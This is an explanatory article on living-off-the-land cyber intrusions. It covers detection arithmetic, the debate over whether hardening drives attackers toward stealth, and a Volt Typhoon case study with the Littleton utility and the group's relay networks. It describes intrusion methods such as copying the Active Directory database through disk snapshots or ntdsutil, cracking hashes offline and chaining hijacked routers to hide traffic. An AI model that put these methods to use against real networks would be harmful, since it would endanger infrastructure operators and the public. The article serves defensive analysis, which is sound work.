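# Living-off-the-land intrusions and whether hardening pushes attackers toward stealth

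## How intruders are noticed, and what living off the land means

Living off the land means carrying out an intrusion with tools and features already on the victim's systems instead of imported malware. Every large network has such tools because its administrators need them to run commands on remote machines, schedule tasks, copy databases and change settings on many computers at once. An intruder who uses them does much of what an administrator does and leaves much the same records. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies from five countries reported in *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) that Chinese and Russian state groups had used the method to break into critical infrastructure and keep their access.

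Defenders respond with hardening, which means any change that makes a system harder to enter, misuse or hide in, including patching, restricting access and logging. Security practitioners disagree about how this affects capable intruders. Some expect the extra defenses to make intruders commit mistakes, so that more of them get caught, while others expect intruders to learn quieter methods. Both expectations depend on how defenders notice intruders, which is by distinguishing the records an intrusion leaves from those of ordinary work.

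### What an ordinary intrusion leaves behind

An intruder who wants files from a company's Windows office network might email an employee a document containing a script. When the employee opens the document, the script starts a command interpreter, a program that carries out typed instructions. Windows can log every program that starts, along with the text of the command and the "parent" program that launched it, so the log would show that a word processor launched a command interpreter. The intruder might instead buy the employee's password and log in through the company's remote-access gateway. This is a valid account, meaning a login that the system accepts as legitimate, and the log would hold little more than an account name, a time and a source address.

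One employee's machine seldom contains what the intruder came for, so the intruder next tries to get better credentials. The richest store of them in a Windows network is the directory database on the domain controller, the server that controls who may log in where. Microsoft's maintenance utility ntdsutil can copy this database, and CISA describes a state group that used it to extract hashed (scrambled) passwords. Such a theft can leave records of the utility starting, new files being created, an attempt to open the database and the use of special privileges, but an administrator backing up the directory can produce all of those records too.

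Once the intruder has an administrator's password, they begin lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. A common tool for this is PsExec, a Microsoft program that runs commands on a remote machine. The first machine logs a program start, the second logs a login, and any network sensor between them logs a connection. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) notes that PsExec leaves reliable traces, but that defenders see them only when they examine records from the machine, the network and the Windows settings database together.

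The traces left by the last step of an intrusion depend on the intruder's goal. Stealing files usually leaves a large archive and an unusual outbound transfer. Ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the criminals can demand payment, is obvious by the next morning. Pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access for later disruption, leaves the fewest traces, because the intruder has reached the goal once the access works and then only needs to check occasionally that it still does.

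These records help only if someone has turned on logging and kept the logs. According to CISA, default settings miss a good deal, some vendors charge extra for detailed logs, and traces in network traffic are lost unless a sensor captures them. Some intruders also erase the logs on machines they control, so CISA tells organizations to keep copies in a central store that nobody can alter.

### Three ways of recognizing an intruder

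The simplest method compares the fingerprint of each file on a machine with those of known malware. False alarms are rare, but even a trivial change to a file changes its fingerprint. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center at the American non-profit MITRE, rates detections by robustness, meaning the effort an adversary must spend to evade them. Evading a fingerprint check takes almost no effort. The method also can't detect the misuse of a built-in tool, because the file is genuine and carries Microsoft's signature.

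Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on computers and servers, records what programs do, raises alerts, and can block a program or isolate a machine. Its rules describe behavior that seldom has an innocent reason, such as a word processor starting a command interpreter. *ProblemChild* (Filar and French, 2020) extends this idea with a detector that scores each pair of parent and child programs by how malicious it looks and how rare it is on that network, then groups the pairs into chains. On data from a simulated attack modeled on the Chinese group APT3, the detector reduced about 50,000 program starts to 40 clusters for a person to review. It missed the attacker's use of remote desktop and the creation of a new account, because program starts were not the main sign of either. Filar and French acknowledge that nobody was working on the test machines during the attack, which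 made the attacker easier to notice than it would normally be.

The remaining method starts from a baseline, a description of what is normal on a network, and flags departures from it. In CISA's examples, an ordinary office worker never opens a command prompt, and a domain administrator's account should log in only to domain controllers. A baseline can expose an intruder whose methods match no rule, but it also flags legitimate activity that is unusual, such as an administrator working on a Sunday, and someone has to maintain it. CISA's red teams, which break into networks to test them, often found organizations with no baseline, and the agency reports that defenders rarely detected the teams' living-off-the-land activity.

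Better software does not remove the underlying problem of ambiguous techniques, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* defines as those whose observable traces are not enough to establish malicious intent. It proposes using context to judge intent. The Center's *Context to Determine Intent* lays out past attacks step by step and finds that data often left the network right after someone had packed it into an archive. Compressing files is innocent on its own, but it is more suspicious when the files are then sent to an unfamiliar address.

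### The boundaries of the term

Three definitions of living off the land all cover tools that were present before the intruder arrived, but they differ on which tools count. Filar and French count only programs that carry Microsoft's signature and come pre-installed. Ongun, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, also include programs that users have installed. CISA extends the definition to third-party software for remote support, patching and device management, because such software can run commands on every machine it manages.

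PsExec is a borderline case because Microsoft offers it as a separate download rather than shipping it with Windows. An intruder who runs a copy that the victim's administrators already use is living off the land. If the intruder brings a copy instead, the file is still genuine and will pass a fingerprint check, but its arrival departs from the baseline on a network where nobody uses PsExec. A strict reading of the definition excludes an imported copy, although CISA simply calls PsExec a common living-off-the-land tool.

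People often confuse living off the land with fileless malware, which is malicious code that runs in memory without a file of its own on the disk. The intruder still wrote or bought that code and brought it in. The two ideas overlap when an intruder brings in a malicious script and runs it in memory through PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows. An intruder who only types administrative commands uses no malware. Living off the land can also put files on the disk. Ongun and colleagues give the example of certutil, a Windows utility for managing security certificates that can also download files, including malicious ones.

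Security vendors generally count an attack as "malware-free" if they found no malicious file, though the exact rule varies by vendor. The category includes living off the land, but also attacks that use an imported copy of PsExec and fraud in which someone uses a stolen password to read a victim's email. A growing malware-free share is therefore weak evidence about the use of built-in tools in particular.

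Living off the land is distinct from using valid accounts. A stolen login gets an intruder in, while living off the land describes what the intruder does next, and either can occur without the other. An intruder may log in with a stolen password and then install ordinary malware, or may enter through a software flaw and use built-in tools without stealing a login. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state group that worked inside American infrastructure, did both. This combination is hard for defenders to spot because a genuine account is running a genuine tool, and the records of both look routine.

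### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose that a network logs 10 million commands a day and that 100 of them are an intruder's. (The figures are illustrative.) A detector catches 99% of the hostile commands and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alert has about a 1% chance of finding the intruder. The general formula is

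share of alerts that are real = (d × h) / (d × h + f × b)

where h is the number of hostile commands, b the number of legitimate ones, d the fraction of hostile commands that the detector catches, and f the fraction of legitimate ones that it wrongly flags. Because b is 100,000 times as large as h, even a tiny f fills the queue with false alarms.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument with a smaller network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each touching ten records. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, even if the detector missed nothing. The rate would have to fall to 0.001% for two alarms in three to be genuine, and Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate while catching half of the intrusions. He expected security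 staff to learn to ignore the alarms.

Later work on living-off-the-land commands ran into the same problem. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) trained a detector on 16 Windows tools and tested it on 83 hostile commands. It caught all 83, while Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus, caught 8. Some of the 83 came from the training data, which inflates the result. On a live stream of commands from many client machines, the detector produced far more false alarms than Stamp had expected, which he attributed to the base rate. He concluded that such a system should not raise alerts without further filtering, and that human analysts would still be needed.

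The 99% in the example is also generous. In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report a detector that catches 81.8% of hostile commands at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a test on 50 documented Volt Typhoon commands and 50 legitimate uses of the same tools, it caught 94% of the hostile commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the legitimate ones, a hundred times the rate assumed above. Fifty commands is a tiny sample, but the result is plausible because most commands on a network are easy to clear, and the difficult ones come from administrators. Similarly, Filar and French's false alarms came mainly from one administrator's machine, which used PowerShell scripts for updates and routine chores.

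Better detectors reduce false alerts by lowering f, the false-alarm rate, and hardening can reduce them by lowering b, the number of legitimate commands. CISA advises organizations to choose a small set of administrative tools, log their use in detail, and block or raise an alert on all others, because this reduces the noise defenders must sift through. If such restrictions cut legitimate use from 10 million commands a day to 100,000, the same detector would raise about 100 false alerts and 99 true ones, so about half of its alerts would be real. Lowering the detector's false-alarm rate a hundredfold would have the same effect.

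| Illustrative case | Legitimate commands a day | Hostile commands a day | Share of hostile commands caught | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open network | 10 million | 100 | 99% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Open network, weaker detector | 10 million | 100 | 82% | 82 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Restricted network | 100,000 | 100 | 99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
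| Restricted network, intruder adapts | 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The bottom row assumes that the intruder adapts, sending ten commands instead of a hundred and using only those that administrators still use. The detector then catches only half. The defender is still better off than on the open network, but most of the gain is lost.

Counting single commands somewhat overstates the analyst's difficulty. An intruder's commands tend to come from a few machines and accounts, so true alerts cluster, and a detector like ProblemChild is built to find these clusters. But false alarms triggered by administrators also cluster.

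### Do layers of defense catch intruders or teach them?

Bejtlich (2009) argues in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that once an intruder is inside, the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to begin a response, and that detection becomes more likely the further the intruder spreads. This reverses the position described in an old computer security saying, that the defender must protect everything while the intruder needs only one opening.

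A calculation, again with illustrative numbers, shows how strong this effect could be. If each action has a 2% chance of drawing attention, the chance that at least one does is 18% over ten actions and 64% over fifty. Each new layer of defense either raises the 2% or forces the intruder to take more actions. The calculation assumes that the chances are independent, and often they are not. For example, CISA's red teams kept finding overly broad exceptions for PsExec, and an exception that lets the tool through once will let it through every time. Bejtlich added the condition that the defender must be able to see what happens on the machines. Security teams often cannot arrange this, because the machines belong to other departments.

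Guido (2014) made an economic argument for the same view in *C2*, a message to a security mailing list. Attackers have limited resources and cannot invest equally in breaking in, staying in and communicating with the machines they control, so they have to choose among them. A defender who covers more of these stages makes that choice harder.

The rival claim is that defenses push intruders toward quieter methods. Ongun and colleagues write that advanced attackers looked for other ways to stay hidden as antivirus products got better at finding malicious files. Filar and French say the same of products that use machine learning to detect malware. Neither paper measures the shift, which both present as background in the introduction. Most of the researchers on the two papers worked for companies that sell endpoint defenses.

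A plausible mechanism, though, is that intruders may read a machine's defensive settings and switch to methods it does not log. CISA points out that any user of a machine can, by default, read the rules of Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool. A month after describing the intruder's dilemma, Bejtlich (2009), in *The Problem with Automated Defenses*, called automated defenses the easiest to penetrate, because an intruder can try against them repeatedly. This is compatible with the dilemma, because an intruder can buy a security product to rehearse against in private, but not the baseline of a particular power company.

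Even a clear rise in living off the land would not prove that hardening caused it. Built-in tools spare intruders the work of developing custom ones, as CISA notes, so they would be attractive even on a network with no defenses. A selection effect may also change which attacks are observed, although no attacker has changed behavior. If antivirus stops the people who use malware, the intrusions that last long enough to be investigated will mostly be the quiet ones. Displacement means that the same attackers switched method, target or place because a defense blocked the old one. Showing it requires following a particular group from before the defense arrived to after.

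Intruders who do change course may also become easier to detect. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of intruders' techniques, used to have a single category for evading defenses, which its *Updates* (2026) split into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The security vendor D3 Security, in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, describes Stealth as hiding malicious activity within legitimate behavior, and Defense Impairment as actively disabling or degrading security measures. Sabotaging an EDR product may give an intruder more time, but it is likely to produce a record that a defender will recognize as hostile.

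Both claims can hold on the same network, since more layers of defense give the intruder more chances to make a mistake, while practice makes a mistake less likely each time. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much staying quiet limits what the intruder can do. In the arithmetic above, an intruder who cuts fifty actions to ten lowers the chance of discovery from 64% to 18%, but that helps only if ten actions are enough to reach the goal.

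## Volt Typhoon inside American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations and stole administrators' passwords, but did little else. Microsoft and the security agencies of five countries made the campaign public in May 2023. By February 2024 the American agencies had found that the campaign reached further than they first knew and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a future crisis.

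The Volt Typhoon campaign is an extreme case of quiet intrusion, but that alone does not show that hardening made the group quiet. Judging that requires knowing what the intruders did, what exposed them, and how well their victims had defended themselves.

### From the firewall to the directory database

The fullest account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory CISA wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partner agencies. It draws on investigations at organizations that Volt Typhoon had broken into. The group adapted its methods to each victim but usually followed the same sequence.

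The intruders began by studying the organization from outside to learn how its network was laid out, which security measures it used, who its main administrators were and how its staff normally behaved. Some of this came from web searches and the victim's own website. The research probably helped them stay hidden later. CISA reports that in some cases they may have avoided using stolen logins outside normal working hours, when a login is more likely to raise an alert.

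They then entered through an edge device, meaning a router, firewall, VPN gateway or similar appliance between a network and the internet. These appliances must be reachable from the internet, and they usually cannot run EDR. The group often exploited flaws for which attack code was already public, but it could also find and use zero-days, which are flaws that the manufacturer has not yet patched. Such an attack doesn't require anyone to open an email attachment, so there is no suspicious email for an employee to report. After the first break-in, the intruders often returned through the victim's own VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to work remotely, so their traffic looked like a remote employee's.

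They next needed an administrator's password. Sometimes they got it by exploiting another flaw to raise their privileges, and sometimes it was already stored on the appliance. In one case, the appliance held the login of a domain administrator, who controls the whole Windows network. Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* (2023) describes a similar method, in which the group extracted the directory account used by a Fortinet appliance and then tried that account on other machines.

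The intruders used an administrator's login to open remote desktop sessions to the domain controller, as an administrator would. They also read its records of successful logins, which defenders keep to catch intruders. John Lambert, who founded Microsoft's threat intelligence team, explained on the podcast *Malicious Life* that these records show which machine each administrator works from, and that an intruder who reaches that machine can steal the administrator's credentials. Administrators routinely look through login records, so this attracts little attention.

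The intruders' main target there was the database of Active Directory, Microsoft's directory system, which contains hashed passwords. Windows locks this file while the server is running, so the intruders had Windows take a snapshot of the disk, a feature often used for backups, and copied the database from the snapshot. Microsoft also saw them use ntdsutil to create the installation files that administrators use to set up an additional domain controller. These files contain the same hashes. Both methods are legitimate maintenance tasks, but few organizations set up new domain controllers very often, so creating the installation files is probably easier to notice than the intruders' other steps if somebody is looking.

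The intruders took the database away and, CISA believes, cracked the passwords on their own computers. Cracking means guessing a password, hashing the guess and comparing the result with the stolen hash. Because this happens outside the victim's network, it causes no failed logins or account lockouts there. Each cracked password gives the intruders the use of a valid account, which can let them back in even if the victim fixes the flaw they first used.

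After that they did very little. They looked for routes to operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power and water supply, and tried manufacturers' default passwords on some of those machines. Otherwise they mostly came back from time to time to check that their access still worked and to collect fresh passwords.

### What investigators found on the networks

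The agencies saw signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. At one victim it had probably taken the directory database from three domain controllers over four years, and at another it took the database twice in nine months. Repeated theft makes sense for a group that wants to keep its access, because an old copy of the database becomes less useful as people change their passwords and leave their jobs.

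In one episode, the intruders connected to a network administrator's workstation and tried to copy the web browser's history file. The attempt failed and left an error in the log, so they disconnected and took an archive that probably held the same data. About four months later, they returned for the browser's stored logins and the key that decrypts them.

There is less evidence that the group reached physical equipment. CISA reports one confirmed case in which the intruders moved to a control system and were in a position to move to a second. In other cases, the agencies found only that the intruders could have reached one. At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving to a file server, a domain controller and two management servers. One of those servers was next to OT equipment and had a remote-login program with saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical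 substation. The intruders listed these connections, but CISA says only that they potentially had access to the systems on the list.

The five-year figure describes some victims and is not an average. A long dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and detection, may mean that the intruder was hard to see or that nobody was looking. CISA found that many organizations lacked baselines, which suggests that the second cause was common.

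The security company Secureworks had encountered the same group under another name, and described three of its investigations in *Chinese Cyberespionage Group BRONZE SILHOUETTE Targets U.S. Government and Defense Organizations*. In June 2021, the intruders obtained the directory database within 90 minutes of getting in. In an investigation a year later, file dates suggested that they had been present for about 13 months. Secureworks says the group works in short bursts. This gives defenders few chances to notice it, because an alert has to fire and reach someone during or soon after a burst.

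The intruders also made mistakes and left traces, so someone with the right logs and the time to read them could have found the group. Microsoft saw them adjust and repeat commands several times, apparently unsure how an unfamiliar system would respond. Copying the directory database leaves entries in a Windows log that usually lasts longer than the main security log. The group deleted some logs to cover its tracks, but clearing the security log creates a new entry. CISA advises defenders to investigate every such entry because administrators rarely have a reason to clear that log.

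### Tools the group brought with it

A 2024 government fact sheet hosted by IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, states that Volt Typhoon "does not rely on malware" to keep its access and do its work. This fairly summarizes the group's habits, but readers could easily take it to mean that the group never used malware. Microsoft's wording, that the group "rarely uses malware" after breaking in, is closer to the evidence, since investigators found a fair number of tools the group had brought in, some malicious and some ordinary.

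| Imported item | What it is | How the group used it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimikatz | A program that extracts passwords from Windows | Ran it on a server through a stolen administrator account | CISA |
| Fast Reverse Proxy | A free program that makes a machine behind a firewall reachable from outside | Set up a hidden channel to its own servers, under innocent-looking file names | CISA, Microsoft |
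| Impacket | A free toolkit for working with network protocols | Used custom versions in rare cases | Microsoft |
| Magnet RAM Capture | A free forensic tool that copies a computer's memory | Probably searched domain controllers for credentials | CISA |
| Web shells | Small scripts on a web server that run commands sent from outside | Kept access and explored the network in three intrusions | Secureworks |
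| KV Botnet malware | Malicious code for outdated office and home routers | Turned other people's routers into relays for its traffic | CISA |

The group's clearest use of malware was on routers that did not belong to the victims. It built part of its relay network, a chain of hijacked devices that hides where an intruder's traffic comes from, from old Cisco and NETGEAR routers that their manufacturers no longer supported. The US Justice Department later disrupted the network. A utility's EDR could not have found this malware, because it was on somebody else's router. The utility would have seen only a login from an unfamiliar address. "Living off the land" is therefore a good description only of how the group behaved inside a victim's network.

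Some cases are hard to classify. The intruders downloaded an outdated copy of a genuine Microsoft library to an unusual folder on a domain controller and used it to extract credentials. In another network, they tried to use a scanning program that the administrators had installed, which counts as living off the land under CISA's broad definition but not under a stricter one.

Attackers who rely on common tools also share a weakness. In a MITRE notice summarizing a *Dark Reading* article, MITRE analyst Joe Slowik argues that defenders who learn to recognize these behaviors would set back a variety of groups at once, which learning to recognize one group's custom malware does not do.

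### How Microsoft and the agencies found the campaign

Lambert dates Microsoft's interest to August 2021, when an attack on a port in Houston became public. The port was an odd target, and Microsoft's analysts examined the evidence. That November the FBI reported that someone was using a zero-day in FatPipe, a VPN appliance, to plant web shells, but at first nothing connected this to the Houston attack.

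Lambert said on *Malicious Life* that Microsoft linked the intrusions through the distinctive encryption key the attackers used to protect their communications, which he remembered as "something like MAGA2024". Searching for the key elsewhere helped the company work out where the group had been and when. The search led to one, and then a second, of the three telecommunications companies in Guam, an American island of major military importance in the Pacific. By the winter of 2023, the analysts were seeing more and more victims on the American mainland, including water companies in several states.

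Although the group is known for using its victims' own tools, it was detected partly through an encryption key it had brought with it. No administrator has an innocent reason to use an attacker's key, so searching for it produces almost no false alarms, and the base-rate problem that undermines most detection of built-in tools hardly applies. Lambert was speaking from memory, for a company that sells detection products. His account covers only victims where the key or some other known trace turned up, and intrusions that left no such trace would have been missed.

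Microsoft notified the victims it knew of and published its findings on 24 May 2023. It said it could not see other parts of the group's activity and wanted others to look for it. On the same day, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released a joint advisory on the group's methods (Lostri, 2023). The American agencies then investigated more victims, which led to the February 2024 advisory.

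### The utility in Littleton

The best-documented victim is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility in Massachusetts that serves two towns with about 15,000 people in total. It owns no transmission lines and generates no power. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, has spoken about the intrusion in several interviews.

The intruders came in through a flaw in a FortiGate 300D firewall. Fortinet had patched the flaw in December 2022, but the contractor who managed the utility's systems still hadn't installed the patch in August 2023, according to Jessica Lyons, who interviewed Lawler for *The Register*. The utility later fired the contractor. The intruders seem to have entered Littleton in February 2023, about two months after the patch came out, so the flaw was apparently no longer a zero-day by then. Lawler called it one in Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*,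 and it may have been when attackers first used it.

CISA describes an unnamed victim with an unpatched firewall of the same model, and an unnamed water utility that had intruders for nine months, about the time between February and November. One or both may be Littleton. If so, the advisory and the Littleton interviews partly describe the same intrusion, so they are not independent evidence.

Press accounts differ on who noticed the intruders. TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks* credits Dragos, an OT security company that was then installing sensors at the utility. Lyons also reports that the sensors picked up unusual traffic, including communications with China, but does not make clear whether this was before or after the FBI got in touch.

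Lawler told the American Public Power Association, which represents public utilities, that the FBI phoned him on a Friday in November 2023, said that Littleton was one of about 200 victims, and asked him to click on a link. He thought the call was a scam and phoned the local field office to check. Federal agents arrived the following Monday. Lawler saw the sensors' records only after that. They confirmed the extent of the intrusion and showed where the intruders had gone and when.

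Dragos gives a consistent account in its case study and does not claim to have found the intrusion first. According to the company, news of the breach led the utility to abandon the planned timetable and finish installing the sensors quickly. Dragos's analysts then used the sensors to trace the intruders as they moved between machines close to the OT. The FBI had already noticed the intruders, but Lawler did not say how.

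The sensors had been in place for one to three months when the FBI called, depending on whether Lawler's recollection or Lyons's date of August is correct. If they raised an alert in that time, it did not reach Lawler in a form he acted on. This is weak evidence about the sensors' quality, because the installation was unfinished and a new sensor has no baseline to compare with. It does show that installing sensors does not ensure that someone is watching them.

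Dragos told the trade publication SecurityWeek, for *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, that the intruders had been there since February 2023, more than 300 days. That figure must include time after discovery, because the FBI's call came about 290 days in, even counting from February 1. The federal agencies then asked Lawler to leave the firewall open so they could watch the intruders, who were not out until a week before Christmas. Lawler told Lyons that this period made him more uneasy than anything before it, because the utility was deliberately leaving itself exposed.

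Dragos told SecurityWeek that the intruders were after OT operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid. Such data would help an attacker decide where to strike. Dragos wrote in its own study that the stolen information included nothing sensitive about customers. Lawler said that the intruders got into the utility's servers but that he would not call anything related to its substation or engineering compromised. Both accounts can be true if the documents were on office servers, where organizations often keep them, but neither Lawler nor Dragos has published a list of what was taken.

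It is also unclear what kept the intruders out of the control systems. The article that MITRE summarizes credits network segmentation, dividing a network so that someone in one part cannot freely reach another. The utility's own description suggests otherwise. Lawler told the American Public Power Association that the network had been flat, so anyone with administrative credentials could reach all of it, and Dragos lists the mixing of office and OT traffic among the utility's problems before the sensors were installed. Some partial barrier may have existed, but the utility isolated the key parts of its network from one another when it rebuilt everything after the intrusion, so segmentation is more likely a lesson Littleton took from the intrusion than the reason the control systems were spared. The intruders may not have tried to go further before the agencies removed them.

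### Espionage or preparation for sabotage

The published accounts describe no case of Volt Typhoon disrupting anything. Analysts therefore inferred its purpose from its targets and behavior, and their conclusions changed over time. In May 2023 Microsoft said the group typically spied and expected it to continue, but had only "moderate confidence" that it was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis. Secureworks, which had dealt with intrusions at government and defense organizations, thought the group was gathering intelligence. By February 2024 the American agencies had "high confidence" that it was pre-positioning itself to disrupt operational technology (OT).

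They reasoned partly from the choice of victims. Governments, defense companies and telecommunications companies hold or carry secrets, but Lambert argued on *Malicious Life* that a water company has almost no intelligence worth collecting, which leaves disruption as the likely reason to break into one. Their other main argument was that the group did little with its access. A spy with an administrator's password would normally start looking for documents, but Volt Typhoon kept its passwords up to date and took little else. CISA judged that what it did collect, such as diagrams of switchgear and control systems, would mainly help someone who wanted to cause physical effects.

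Espionage can explain more of this than the agencies' wording suggests. Spies also keep access in reserve, and two telecommunications companies in Guam would interest any intelligence service that follows the American military. A small victim may also be useful in attacks on others. Secureworks found that the group sent stolen data to a hacked server at another organization in the same line of business, where the traffic would look normal. Lawler himself could think of no reason beyond reconnaissance and espionage, telling Lyons that "we had a hole and they found it". If the group was scanning for a particular unpatched firewall, it may have hit some victims because they were slow to patch rather than because they mattered to Chinese war plans.

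The intruders' interest in operational technology (OT) is the evidence hardest to explain as spying. Default passwords to industrial equipment are of little use to a spy, or to someone who only wants to relay traffic through the network. But this evidence comes from a few victims, with a confirmed move to a control system at only one of them. The agencies' reading, that the group was positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure, seems the most likely one for the utilities, but espionage explains the government, defense and telecommunications victims at least as well. One group could easily have been doing both. Even for the utilities, the records can't show whether the group planned to attack or only wanted the option, because the preparations would look the same.

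China denies any involvement, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. The denial does not offer another explanation for what the intruders were doing in a water utility. It is also weak evidence, since a government would probably deny either espionage or sabotage. Press reports have described a supposed Chinese admission, which a commentary in Lawfare called "as clear as mud".

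### How well defended the victims were

The known victims are poor evidence that hardening made Volt Typhoon quiet, because many of them had done little hardening and probably would not have noticed a much noisier intrusion. CISA describes some as small organizations with limited cybersecurity capabilities. One victim had an unpatched firewall with a domain administrator's login stored on it. Littleton had a missed patch, a flat network and old passwords on key systems. The organization that Secureworks investigated in June 2021 let people log in to its remote-access system with only a password, and the intruders had a domain administrator's password.

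The group was careful anyway, and in much the same way from one victim to the next, which suggests that caution was its standing practice rather than a reaction to each network's defenses. It may still have learned that practice from better-defended targets, since it also attacked government and defense organizations, and a method good enough for those would work in a small town. The group seems to have thought about defenders in general. It studied security measures before entering, and in a few cases Microsoft saw it check whether it was on a virtual machine, where security researchers often run suspicious programs. But nobody has published a comparison of how the group behaved before and after a victim tightened its defenses.

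Secureworks proposed a different cause in 2023. It had seen Chinese groups become more secretive in recent years, especially against Western targets. This was likely because the US Justice Department had indicted Chinese nationals for hacking, security companies had publicly exposed Chinese operations, and China's leaders had probably responded by pressing their hackers to avoid further embarrassment. On this view, Volt Typhoon feared being named more than being blocked. That would explain why it took care even on networks nobody was watching, since an investigator might still read the logs years later.

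The idea is plausible, but Secureworks offers it as a judgment without testing it. A test would need a period when the group was careless, and the public record has none. The group was already using built-in tools and deleting its files in June 2021, in the earliest investigation Secureworks describes. The web shells of 2021 and 2022 could be left over from a noisier style, but different companies investigated different victims, so the group may not have changed its methods even though the reports differ. The mission alone might also explain the group's caution, because access meant to last until a war is no use if someone finds it first.

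The advisory also has a selection effect, because the agencies based it on organizations that the group had entered. It would not include a utility that patched its firewall in December 2022 and kept the intruders out, or one that caught them in the first week and told nobody. In Littleton, the missing patch would have closed the route that the intruders took, but the case does not show whether they would then have tried another way in or moved on to a utility with the same firewall whose contractor was slower to patch it.

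## What Volt Typhoon changed after it was exposed

Volt Typhoon's methods became public in May 2023, and that December the FBI dismantled a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its traffic. The group kept operating, so its behavior before and after these setbacks can be compared. Neither setback hardened any particular victim's systems, but both show how a careful group reacts when a defense starts to work against it.

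Most of the evidence comes from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of Lumen, an American telecommunications company that carries internet backbone traffic. Lumen can see which machines exchange data even when neither keeps a log. It sees much less of what an intruder does inside a victim's network, so the comparison mainly covers how the group reached its victims.

### The KV botnet and its takedown

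The KV botnet, a set of hijacked devices under common control, had been running since at least February 2022. Its KV cluster relayed traffic for manual operations against valuable targets, and its JDY cluster scanned the internet to find such targets. Lumen linked KV relays to intrusions at telecommunications companies and a government body in Guam. It concluded that Volt Typhoon was at least one of the botnet's users and believed the group had other relay networks.

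The KV cluster was already discreet. It usually had fewer than 100 infected devices in any month. Its malware ran under the name of an ordinary program and deleted its own files. It ran only in memory, so restarting a router removed the infection and the operators had to break in again.

The exposure in May 2023 interrupted this work but did not change it much. The operators stopped in the third week of May and resumed in August with about 100 new infections, targeting the same industries. They had moved to a new server three days before Microsoft and the agencies published. Since the operators changed servers routinely, a server change after an exposure may not be a reaction to it.

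The takedown had a much larger effect. The first warrant is dated 6 December 2023, and *KV-botnet*, by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, estimates that within two days the FBI was sending commands to the infected routers to remove the malware and protect them against reinfection. The operators seem to have noticed at once. They tried to recapture their devices for eight hours without a break on 8 December, nearly ten hours the next day and another hour on 11 December. They contacted more than 3,000 devices, including about a third of all NETGEAR ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Until then they had broken into just over 100 devices in an average month.

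Pressure therefore made a quiet operation very noisy for a few days. The noise also helped Lumen, which discarded traffic to the botnet's servers in December and to its backup servers in January. When the US Justice Department announced the takedown on 31 January 2024, Lumen could find no new control servers and considered the KV cluster inert.

The JDY cluster survived the takedown. Lumen suspected that the FBI had concentrated on the KV cluster, and that the operators neglected JDY while they tried to save KV, which was more valuable. JDY went silent for about 15 days and shrank from around 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January, but it later recovered. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs reported on an expanded JDY botnet in June 2026, and The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers* puts it at more than 1,500 devices, about its original size.

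### Relays built for a single session

*Silent Train*, published by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs on 28 October 2026, described a different way of hiding traffic, which Lumen had been following for three years. Lumen uses the name more for a method than for a network. Volt Typhoon now assembled a chain of hijacked devices when it needed one and took it apart afterwards, whereas the KV operators had kept a stock of infected routers.

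The operators began a session on a rented server outside the United States. They broke into poorly protected devices through management pages open to the internet and linked them into chains, so that traffic passed through one or more foreign devices and left through one in the United States. The victim saw a connection from an American address, often a household or small business, so blocking foreign traffic or known bad addresses did not help. Some chains had as many as six hops, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network*. Michael Horka, who led the research at Lumen, told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, that the group could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average.

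Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* reports that the operators added only a temporary remote-login service, some keys and a few configuration files to the devices, used the devices' own tools for the rest, and deleted everything at the end. The group usually avoided malware, and the KV botnet had been the clearest exception. With Silent Train, the group was largely living off the land on its relays too.

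| | KV cluster | Silent Train |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to January 2024 | From November 2023 |
| Devices | Mainly outdated NETGEAR, Cisco and DrayTek equipment | More than 27 classes, from home routers to company firewalls and servers |
| Software on the relays | Custom malware held in memory | A temporary login service and the device's own tools, later also free tunneling programs |
| Time in use | Days to months | Usually one session, but one to three months for some company systems from early 2025 |

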